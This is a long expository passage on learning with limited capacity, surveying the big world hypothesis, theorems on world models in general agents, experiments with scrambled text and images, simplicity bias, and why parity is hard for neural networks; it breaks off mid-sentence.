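Three bits identify the driver's best road, however complicated the rest of the town is. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that many problems don't reduce to so few bits. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment".

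The driver can ignore nearly all of the town's details, so the size of the world alone proves little. The hypothesis matters if the relevant part of the world is also too big for the agent to represent. *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a page by the Canadian research institute Amii about a talk by Javed, describes this stronger version, in which the agent cannot represent even the optimal policy. Such an agent never finishes learning what matters, so it has to keep choosing what to track. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) says it must "ingest, retain, and eject the right information".

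Choosing what to remember is harder than finding the best current action. Suppose the driver remembers the fastest road but not which bridge each of the others crosses. If that road closes, choosing randomly among the remaining seven takes her about 41 minutes on average. If she had remembered the bridges, she could have kept her average to 30 minutes. That knowledge was useless while the fast road was open, so a learner that kept only what improved its current choices would have dropped it.

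A small agent also has to be able to relearn. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers argue that agents have to keep updating their approximations. They have founded Oak Lab to build such agents.

Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers are unlikely to solve the problem, because the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. A trader who buys a faster computer, for example, faces rivals who have bought one too. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that an agent is also part of its own world, so a complete model would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

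*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) compares how fast a decision-maker's cognitive resources grow with how fast its environment becomes more complex. If its resources grow faster, its best achievable loss falls towards zero. If they grow no faster, its memory per state of the world does not grow, and under a further assumption its performance eventually gets worse even though it has more memory in total. So whether an agent lives in a big world depends on whether its resources or its environment's complexity grows faster.

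*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). They argue that as larger models solve more tasks, fewer functions can solve all of them, so the models converge on the same representation of reality. The set of value-equivalent models shrinks in a similar way. Neither hypothesis has been proven, and a model could converge on a good representation of some domains while remaining far too small for others.

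### What competence at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at enough long-term goals can't do without an accurate model. Their theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The agent can always see which state it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
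- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.

A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent doesn't act at random, and for every goal of depth up to *n*, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Then an observer who sees only what the agent would do for each goal can estimate every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

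$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of goals that differ only in how often something has to happen. Suppose we want to learn from the driver's choices how often a variable road is fast, meaning that it takes 20 minutes. We ask her either to leave by the front door today and then have at most *k* fast journeys in her next 100 on that road, or to leave by the back door and then have more than *k*. If *k* is 20, a competent driver leaves by the back door, because she will almost certainly have more than 20 fast journeys. If *k* is 80, she leaves by the front. Her choice switches when *k* is near 50, so we learn that the road is fast about half the time. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for all goals up to depth *n*, but their proof needs only *n* simple goals of this kind.

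The bound tightens as the agent becomes more competent or can pursue deeper goals. If a transition has a 50% chance of occurring, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate at depth 101 must encode that probability to within 0.075. At depth 10,001, an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate must encode it to within about 0.022. An agent that fails most long tasks may therefore need an accurate model to succeed as often as it does.

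The theorem's guarantee is weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, 90% competence at depth 101 allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of the true probability would take a depth of about 222,000. The theorem therefore allows an agent to ignore most rare events, even if some of them would be disastrous.

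Short-sighted agents are exempt from this requirement. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the state immediately after its first action, even perfect choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. If the driver has to arrive within 25 minutes tomorrow, she should take a variable road, whether it is fast 1% of the time or 99%, because the steady one never gets her there in time. She needs to know which road has the better odds, but not what the odds are. When a goal has many steps, she has to compare combinations of odds, so their sizes matter.

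Real agents rarely meet a performance guarantee on every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless for them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth the agents could handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for recovering a model, at least in very small environments.

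### How far the theorem extends

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions by allowing the agent to act at random and to see only part of the environment. The result requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two halves of every either-or goal would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. For deterministic agents in fully visible environments, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error can then shrink roughly in proportion to one over the depth instead of one over its square root.

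The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes defines goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If goals are defined only by what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. The goals in the proof also have no deadline, so an agent can wander at random until it has completed enough steps. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were penalized. Delay is a disadvantage for almost every practical goal, so this is a serious gap between the theorem and ordinary competence.

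Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's choices contain the information in its "model", and they are careful not to claim that the agent uses that information to plan.

### The range of goals and the room to forget

The theorem is compatible with the results on value equivalence because the two concern different ranges of goals. Each time the driver's goals widen, she loses some simplifications that were safe before. If she only wants the shortest average journey, she can replace a road's changing times with their average. If her model also has to give the right chance of meeting every possible deadline, it needs the whole distribution of times. If she has to choose well among long sequences of journeys, her choices themselves depend on that distribution.

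Even then, she can ignore anything that no goal depends on. The theorem takes the list of states as given, so if the description of the town leaves out radio songs, no goal can be about them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a world model for such agents doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. But a designer who doesn't know an agent's future goals can't be sure which aspects are safe to leave out.

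The theorem also limits how general an agent can be in a big world. Richens and colleagues conclude that where learning the dynamics is infeasible, no agent can be guaranteed to be competent at long-term goals, and agents must do some of their learning during the task. Javed and Sutton would expect this to be the usual situation. Such an agent could be competent at some goals and keep relearning as its circumstances changed, but its model would be accurate only for parts of the world.

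Nobody knows how to efficiently learn the secret parity with 500 flips and 10% noise. Given the flips, the chance that the last bit is 1 is either 90% or 10%. An agent with 90% competence at depth 101 would have to encode that chance to within about 0.045, so it would have to know the parity. No known efficient learner could therefore be general in the theorem's sense in a world with such blocks.

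## Experiments that restrict the patterns in the data

Researchers can measure how much prediction depends on each class of pattern in ordinary text and images by removing that class from the data and checking how much worse a learner predicts. The theorems about limited learners don't give this amount. To find out how much usable information scrambling text destroys, researchers have to train a model on the scrambled text, so that it can learn to use whatever is left. A model trained only on ordinary text may do badly on scrambled text just because it has never seen any.

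### Removing patterns from distant text

In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) retrained a language model from scratch for each kind of damage, using about 103 million words of Wikipedia. The model predicts one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Some versions could also see 512 tokens of earlier text. O'Connor and Andreas damaged only that earlier text and measured, using the definition of usable information from Xu and colleagues, how much of its benefit disappeared:

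$$\text{share lost} = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{absent}} - L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where each *L* is the log loss of a model trained with the earlier text in that condition.

| What happens to the earlier text | Share lost over the next 256 tokens | Share lost over the 256 after that |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all its words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word blocks | 31% | 50% |
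| Shuffle the words inside each three-word block | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of its sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace it with the text that came before it | 55% | 69% |

The last row shows that distant text does more than reveal the topic, since the replacement text usually has the same topic. Nouns provide much of the benefit: deleting all other words removed only 20% of it over the first 256 tokens. The paper's abstract understates the losses. It reports a loss below 15% for shuffling words within sentences, but in the detailed results that shuffle removed 55% of the benefit at the longer range.

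These are shares of a small improvement. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered the model's perplexity by roughly 4%. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits, so log loss fell by about 0.06 bits per token. A learner that missed 84% of this improvement would have a log loss only about 0.05 bits per token higher.

Average loss also doesn't show which tasks depend on the small remainder. Shuffling words within three-word blocks can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". This raises average loss only slightly, because the same words tend to turn up later in either story, but it would lead to the wrong answer to a question about who was bitten.

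At the longer range, deleting everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs slightly improved predictions. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shortened text gave the model less to overfit. Filling the freed space with nouns and verbs from even further back made almost no difference. Retraining the model on the shortened text matters, because predictions were much worse when words were deleted only at test time.

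### Training on scrambled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) also scrambled nearby words. They trained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter network that learns by filling in hidden words, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. In one version of the data, they shuffled every sentence so that no word stayed in its original position. In others, they shuffled the words but kept short runs together. As a baseline, they also trained on words drawn at random, matching the overall word frequencies.

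The researchers then fine-tuned each network, which means they trained it further on examples of a particular task, all with normal word order. After fine-tuning, the network trained on fully scrambled sentences was on average only 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. The random-word network was 18 points less accurate. So most of the benefit of pre-training for these tasks came from learning which words occur together in a sentence.

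A test of grammar without fine-tuning gave a very different result:

| Test | Ordinary text | Runs of four words kept | Fully scrambled | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (fine-tuned) | 86.1% | 83.8% | 82.6% | 71.9% |
| Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? (fine-tuned) | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 58.6% |
| Is the verb singular or plural? (no fine-tuning) | 91.2% | 66.9% | 59.0% | 65.4% |

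The verb test uses sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are here". Random guessing gets 50% right. A network that has learned only which words occur together has little information about which noun the verb must agree with.

Fine-tuning supplied some of the missing knowledge. When Sinha and colleagues scrambled the fine-tuning examples as well, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks. The network trained on scrambled text could still represent word order, and could start using it when a task required it. Another network, trained on normally ordered text but with no information about word positions, reached only 57% on the second test in the table, even after fine-tuning. Removing a pattern from the training data therefore restricts a learner less than making it unable to represent the pattern.

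The scrambling also removed less information about word order than it appeared to. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into fragments. The fragments of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, and the network could learn from them that neighbouring positions matter. Short sentences also keep some of their order, since in an ordinary random shuffle of five words, each neighbouring pair has a one in five chance of staying together in the right order.

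Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use a network's internal representations of two words to predict which came first in the original sentence. Its accuracy was up to 72% for the network trained on scrambled text, about 81% for the ordinary network, and little better than chance for the network without position information.

They also tried harder tasks, such as deciding whom "he" refers to in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". On a group of tasks that depend more on context, the network trained on scrambled text was 8.1 points behind on average, even after fine-tuning. Two of the tasks with the largest gaps came from datasets whose designers had filtered out examples with easy cues. How much ignoring word order lowers the average score therefore depends on how the examples were chosen.

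*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) concludes that an unordered bag of tokens carries almost as much information as the ordered text. Word order can add so little because most possible orders are gibberish. Twenty different words can appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so specifying one takes 61 bits without knowledge of the language. A reader who knows the language can rule out most of these orders and needs far fewer bits to choose among the rest. A single bit may be enough, for example to specify whether the man bit the dog or the dog bit the man.

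### Word order in newer models

Later work suggests the early results were too favourable to scrambling. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) re-examines the fully scrambled network of Sinha and colleagues with a different probe (a method for reading grammatical links between words from a network's representations). The scrambled network's score peaks at 0.093, compared with 0.815 for BERT, a similar network trained on ordinary text. Sinha and colleagues had found a much smaller gap, but their probe itself learned a good deal about grammar. It probably supplied much of the grammar it detected, because even the random-word network scored slightly higher than the scrambled one.

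Larger language models also represent scrambled sentences differently from the originals. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly pairs of models represent sentences. The similarity is 0.47 when both models receive the original sentences and 0.44 when one receives paraphrases. It falls to 0.22 when one receives the original words in scrambled order, about the same as for plain lists of words. In the first layer, scrambled sentences align better than paraphrases, but deeper in the network paraphrases align better. These models process word identity first and word order later, but the measurement doesn't show how much worse they would predict if they had never learned word order.

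A learner can recover from some kinds of scrambling if it trains for longer. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) trains BERT models on text with the letters inside each word rearranged. After two million training steps, one version nearly matches the comparison model on a standard set of language tasks. Another version, with a different rearrangement, stops improving. Few English words are anagrams of each other, so the rearranged letters usually still identify the word, and the learner mostly has to learn new spellings.

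Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, tested three recent models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on their own chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. They shuffled these steps and made the model answer immediately. Shuffling whole lines hardly changed scores in competition mathematics. For example, one model scored 78% with or without the shuffle. On programming problems, the same shuffle lowered the three models' scores by 9.6, 6.9 and 2.5 points, so the loss of less than half a point reported in the abstract applies only to mathematics. For the model that scored 78% in mathematics, shuffling every word left that score at 78% but lowered its programming score from 56% to almost zero.

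The difference makes sense because a mathematical answer here is a single number that often appears in the finished working, and hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero. In a program, by contrast, the order of the symbols is part of the answer. The models wrote the working in its normal order before Chen and colleagues shuffled it, so the experiment shows that order matters little for reading off a result, but doesn't test whether a model could have reached that result without the order.

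### Small patches, invisible features and pixel variance

An image classifier that ignores where things are is the counterpart of scrambled text. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one from ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. It computes the evidence for each possible label from each small patch of the image, then adds up the evidence without regard to position. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2% of a standard 224 by 224 image.

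With patches of that size, the right label was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time, out of 1,000 possible labels. The unrestricted ResNet-50 gets about 93%. Even patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. So on this task, a learner can ignore how an object's parts are arranged and keep most of its accuracy. But it would label a photograph of a dog almost the same way if the dog's legs were moved above its head. Brendel and Bethge's result is as much about ImageNet as about vision, because fur or feathers in a small patch usually narrow the possible labels to a few animals.

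People discard different visual patterns. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with the following experiment:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog and change its pixels very slightly until a trained network labels it a cat. The change is too small for a person to notice.
2. Give the altered photograph the label "cat", and do the same for many other photographs and labels.
3. Train a new network on these photographs alone. To a person, the labels look wrong.
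4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance. The tiny changes must therefore contain real regularities that also occur in photographs of actual cats. People see well without using these regularities, so a learner can judge images competently while missing a class of predictive features. A network trained to ignore such small changes typically loses some accuracy on ordinary photographs but is much harder to fool.

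The scoring rule determines which visual patterns count as important. Suppose a learner tries to reproduce a 100-by-100-pixel photograph of a cat, and its score is the sum of its squared errors, so lower is better. If it makes every pixel 50 units too dark, its score is 25 million. If it leaves out the whiskers, which differ from the background by 100 units over 100 pixels, its score is only 1 million. The lighting error is penalized 25 times as much as the missing whiskers, even though the whiskers are more useful for identifying the animal.

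Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun found this conflict in real images in 2024. They divided images into components by how much of the variation between pixels each explained. Classifiers trained on the components that explained most of it did worse than those trained on components that explained little. A learner with limited capacity that is trained to reproduce pixels would tend to learn the less useful components first. This is one reason LeCun researches models that predict abstract features instead.

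### How much structure text, chess and images contain

Finzi and colleagues compared types of data without choosing a task. They estimated each type's epiplexity, or learnable structure, and its time-bounded entropy, or apparent randomness. A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to plot a network's loss during training and take the area between the curve and its final level:

$$\text{structure} \approx \sum_i \left(\text{loss at step } i - \text{final loss}\right).$$

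The area is large when the network keeps learning new patterns for a long time, and small when the data is coin flips or follows a single trivial rule.

Finzi and colleagues' main comparison used a stricter version of this estimate, a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most extractable structure, followed by records of chess games. CIFAR-5M, a large collection of small images, had the least, but it contained the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images was random to these networks, much of it exact pixel values. Structure was also a tiny fraction of the total in text and chess.

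This suggests one reason why training on text carries over to so many other tasks. Finzi and colleagues also used published results on larger models to estimate the same quantities for a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, and text again ranked highest. But the comparison depends on how the data are encoded. Converting images into a coarser code before training raised their measured structure considerably, probably because the network could then use its capacity for larger-scale content. The low figure for raw images is therefore partly a result of training networks to predict pixels.

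A network can also learn more structure from data it predicts less well. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two arrangements. One gave the moves and then the resulting board, which follows from the moves by simple rules. The other gave the board first, so the network had to infer the moves that led to it. The second arrangement produced a higher training loss but also higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, both networks solved chess puzzles equally well, but the one that had seen the board first was significantly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee this benefit, because what a network learns may be irrelevant to the next task.

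The amount of structure also grows with the amount of data. In the limit of unlimited computation, their formula gives

$$S \;\propto\; \mathcal{D}^{\,1-\beta},$$

where 𝒟 is the number of tokens and β describes how quickly more data reduce the loss. For language models β is around 0.28, so ten times as much text contains about five times as much structure. Each additional token teaches less than the one before, but there is always more to learn.

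### The long tail

A natural explanation is that language has a long tail of rare regularities. Suppose we rank the regularities in some kind of data by importance, and the *k*-th contributes a share of the total predictive benefit proportional to *k*⁻¹·⁵. The first contributes 38%. A learner that keeps the first 100 loses about 8% of the total. Keeping the first 10,000, a hundred times as many, cuts the loss by a factor of ten, to about 0.8%.

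How much a learner can drop depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | Lost after keeping 100 | Lost after keeping 10,000 | Lost after keeping 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.006% | 0.00006% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1.34 | 17% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 1.1 | 60% | 38% | 24% |

If the exponent is 2, a learner can ignore nearly all regularities, but if it is 1.1, a learner that has learned a million of them still misses almost a quarter of the benefit.

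Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a long tail can force a good learner to memorise individual examples. Suppose a learner is trained to name animals from 10,000 labelled photographs, and the kinds of animal follow the same *k*⁻¹·⁵ weights. About 440 kinds will appear exactly once, and these will make up about 1.5% of future photographs. If their labels can't be guessed from the other kinds, the learner must remember each single example to name them correctly, and will get that 1.5% wrong if it dismisses every one-off example as noise.

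Some of the one-off examples may be mislabelled, and the learner has to memorise these along with the rare kinds because nothing in the data distinguishes the two. Memorising doesn't help with kinds that never appeared in training, which account for another 4.4% of future photographs. More data would help with those, but better inference from the same data would not.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the argument on standard image collections. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data. For each training image, they compared how often it was labelled correctly by networks that had seen it and by networks that hadn't. A large difference means that a network gets the image right only by memorising it. Removing the memorised images from the training data reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random. Many of the memorised images helped with just a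 few very similar test images, as the argument predicts.

Eric Michaud and colleagues used a long tail of skills to explain scaling laws, the regular way in which a network's loss falls as it grows. In their 2023 model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the frequency of the *k*-th skill is proportional to *k*^−(1+α) and a network with *N* parameters has room for a number of skills proportional to *N*, the loss from the missing skills is proportional to

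$$\sum_{k > cN} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \;\propto\; N^{-\alpha}.$$

The loss declines smoothly although each skill arrives all at once.

They showed this with artificial data made of many parity problems, some much more common than others. The networks learned each parity abruptly, the more common ones first, while the average loss followed a smooth curve. Training could find these parities because each involved only a few bits, unlike the secret parity of 20 flips.

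If the model applied to real language models, we could estimate the tail's exponent from their scaling laws. Finzi and colleagues use a published value of about 0.34 for α, which corresponds to the 1.34 row in the table above. But this is only a rough indication, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's skills and a smooth scaling curve can have other causes.

With a power-law exponent of 1.5, the 20,000th regularity contributes about one part in seven million of the total. But a learner that kept only the first 10,000 can't help someone whose job depends on that regularity, such as a translator of a rare dialect. General competence requires either a very large memory or a way to learn such regularities when needed.

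### Training on artificial patterns alone

The reverse experiment is to train a network on a single artificial class of patterns and test what else it can do. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate language models on different elementary cellular automata, the family that includes rules 30 and 54. On reasoning problems and chess move prediction, models trained on complex automata did better than those trained on uniform or periodic ones, and often better than those trained on highly chaotic ones.

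This fits the epiplexity measurements for rules 15, 30 and 54. Finzi and colleagues note that the most helpful automata belonged to the same class as rule 54, the only one of the three with much learnable structure.

A small experiment by Finzi and colleagues suggests how learning artificial patterns could help with other data. They generated sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol determined the odds of the next. Every sequence had its own randomly chosen odds, and they showed the network only some of these. To predict well, the network had to use the odds it could see and estimate the others from the sequence. It learned to do both, even though the program that generated the data did no estimating, and its loss reached the theoretical minimum for that combination of methods. Estimating odds from recent experience is useful for many kinds of data, so a network that has learned to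 do it has an advantage on tasks with different symbols.

Training on other artificial or unrelated data has also helped. Sinha and colleagues cite experiments in which training on computer-generated fractals prepared networks to recognise real images, and training on music or Java code prepared them for human languages, despite the lack of shared vocabulary. Zachary Shinnick and colleagues continued this work in 2025, reporting that transformers trained on data generated by simple procedures contain modular structures for algorithmic reasoning. They also used similar data as a warm-up for vision networks. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) applies the idea to language models, using data from automata whose rules are neural networks.

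Zhang and colleagues conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity". Their experiments support a weaker claim, that some artificial patterns are better than others at preparing a network for new tasks. However well training on automata prepares a network to learn, it can't supply facts that the automata don't contain. A model trained only on rows of cells must still learn chess notation and the legal moves from chess data, and must learn the names of animals and other uncommon facts from data that contain them. Evidence from working AI systems is needed to determine whether designers can deliberately separate such facts from the ability to reason.

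## Experiments with learners that miss certain patterns

Experiments with scrambled text show how much a learner loses when a pattern is missing from its data. Other experiments leave the data intact and test which patterns a particular learner fails to learn. Most of these learners are neural networks. Nobody designed them to exclude a class of patterns, but their structure and training make some patterns much easier for them to learn than others.

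### A built-in preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues measured a preference for simplicity in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They generated number sequences from short formulae that used addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that generates it. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to more complex sequences, much as Solomonoff's prior does.

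GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters. It generated repetitive ten-bit strings, such as 0101010101, exponentially more often than irregular ones. It also predicted the next bit of repetitive strings better than chance. At least part of the preference therefore comes from the network's structure.

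The preference also helps on data that a network doesn't seem suited to. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on airline delays and advertisement clicks into images, with one pixel per table entry. They then trained a small convolutional network, a type designed for photographs, to predict the labels. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other, so a bias toward local visual patterns didn't help. The network still did well, and a mathematical bound based on how far the researchers could compress the network accounted for most of its accuracy.

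*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) examines how strong a learner's preference for simple functions needs to be. About 2ᴷ functions have a shortest description of *K* bits, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If a learner gives each function a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets about the same total weight. If the weight falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.8*K*), the 100-bit functions together outweigh the 10-bit functions by about 260,000 to one, and a learner that fits its examples will usually do so with a needlessly complex function.

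Mingard and colleagues tested this on functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. They weakened the bias towards simple functions in some networks by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. They trained each network until it fitted 64 of the inputs perfectly, then tested it on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes than the others, though even they favoured the simplest functions over the average one by a factor of about 10²⁵. A learner that chose at random among all the functions fitting its examples did no better than guessing. When the true function was very complex, all the learners did badly.

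The researchers then set a limit on complexity and discarded every function above it. When the limit was below the complexity of the true function, the learners usually couldn't fit even their training examples. As the limit rose above that complexity, the random learner got steadily worse, but the network with the strong preference hardly changed. As in Wilson's curve-fitting experiment, a strong enough preference for simple functions made it unnecessary to exclude complex ones.

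These are tiny problems, although networks trained on standard image collections showed the same trend. Mingard and colleagues also couldn't make the preference much stronger than normal, so their experiments don't show how much harm an excessive preference would do.

### When an easy pattern hides a better one

A classifier that separates white swans from bears by colour will be right about most photographs but wrong about polar bears. Shape is a better guide but more complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce experiments on which of two such features a network learns.

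In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class. Four standard image-recognition networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. When the researchers swapped the vehicles at random, the networks' outputs hardly changed. One of these networks could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy if it had no digits to rely on.

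Ignoring the vehicles didn't reduce accuracy in that test, because the digits were perfectly reliable. Shah and colleagues therefore built artificial data with 50 features in which the easiest one was unreliable. A single threshold on that feature gave the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 features determined the class perfectly, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along it. Networks trained without the easy feature learned the bands and made no mistakes. Networks trained with it used nothing else and reached only about 95% accuracy on new examples. Their accuracy on the training examples was above 98%, so they had probably memorised many of the ambiguous cases.

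A learner with Solomonoff's prior would eventually have switched from the easy feature to the seven bands, which predict better. A learner using only the easy feature has to guess at random on one example in ten, so it loses an average of 0.1 bits per example. Shah and colleagues had rotated the data, so a rule for the bands has to specify a direction in 50 dimensions and six boundaries, which makes 56 numbers. At ten bits each, that is 560 bits, and better predictions would save that much within about 5,600 examples. The networks had enough data to learn the bands perfectly when nothing easier was available, so they probably favoured the easy feature more than its shorter description justified.

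Two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered examples, didn't stop the networks from ignoring the banded features. However, the data were artificial, and features in real images are rarely so separate. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations relied on such datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than those in practical use.

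*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that we should be suspicious of simple solutions to hard problems. Vision took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial rule that seems to solve it probably relies on a shortcut that will fail on somewhat different images. The paper proposes training a deliberately weak network on the same data. If the weak network does well, the data probably contain a shortcut.

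### Patterns that training finds late or never

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a forum discussion by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, roughly explains why networks favour simple functions. A simple function leaves many of a network's parameters free to vary, so a larger share of all possible settings produces it. Kaarel and Dmitry object that this leaves out whether training can find those settings. They give the example of parity, a simple function that is hard to find by training.

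Networks can learn parities of a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network to find the parity of two, three or four bits hidden among 10, 20 or 30 random bits. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. With a suitable step size, every kind of network found the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, where *n* is the total number of bits and *k* is the number in the parity. No method that relies on averages over the data can do much better.

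During most of a typical run, a network's accuracy stayed near chance, and then it rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues conclude that training makes steady progress before the rise, with the weights on the relevant bits growing slightly faster than the others from the beginning, even though this doesn't show in the error. If the networks were searching at random, some would have succeeded almost at once, but the researchers saw no such early success in a million runs. The time a network needed also depended mainly on its starting parameters, and hardly at all on which examples it saw. A learner whose accuracy on a pattern is still near chance may therefore be partway to learning it.

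The signal that drives this growth weakens very quickly as parities get larger. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, put its initial strength for the relevant inputs at around *d*^(−(*k*−1)/2), where *d* is the total number of inputs and *k* is the number in the parity. For a parity of four bits among 100, that is about one part in a thousand. For the secret parity of 20 flips among 50, the same formula would give less than one part in 10¹⁵, although it strictly applies only to parities of a few bits.

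Abbe and colleagues also explain why some functions of many inputs are much easier than parities. They compare

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{with}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4 ,$$

where each *z* is +1 or −1, so that a product of several is their parity. In both cases, the network has to find the four relevant inputs among *d*.

The sum has a longer description, but a network can learn it in stages. The network's lowest possible squared error is 4 before it has found any inputs, 3 once it has found *z*₁, 2 once it has also found *z*₂, and so on down to 0. For the single product, a network that has found three of the four inputs still has the same error as one that has found none. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, training takes around *d* steps for the sum and *d*³ for the product, which is 100 steps and a million steps if *d* is 100.

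They call the quantity that separates these cases the leap. It is the largest number of new variables that any single term introduces when the terms are added one at a time, in the order that keeps this number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the sum and 4 for the product. An intermediate term can reduce it. The product of eight variables has a leap of 8, but if the target also includes the product of the first four, the leap falls to 4 and the number of steps falls from around *d*⁷ to around *d*³.

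Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the leap determines how long ordinary networks take to train on random inputs, except for some exceptional functions. They prove a version for two-layer networks, a representative class of functions and a modified form of training. If the conjecture is right, gradient descent tends to miss patterns where partial knowledge doesn't improve predictions, even if those patterns have short descriptions. Partial knowledge does help with many natural patterns. For example, someone who has learned only to recognise pointed ears can pick out cats better than chance.

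### Functions that depend on every bit

Transformers have a further difficulty with parity, even when there is no secret set to find and the task is only to say whether a whole string contains an even number of ones. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute this to average sensitivity, the number of bits in a typical input that would each change the answer if flipped alone.

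| Function of a string of *n* bits | Average sensitivity | Value when *n* = 101 | Do transformers learn it well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the first bit? | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Are most of the bits 1? | about 0.8√*n* | 8 | Yes |
| Is the number of ones even? | *n* | 101 | No |

Some setting of a transformer's parameters does compute parity, so the pattern isn't beyond what the network can represent. But Hahn and Rofin prove that any such setting is fragile. For long inputs, yes-or-no outputs coded as ±1 and a sufficiently wide network, they show that

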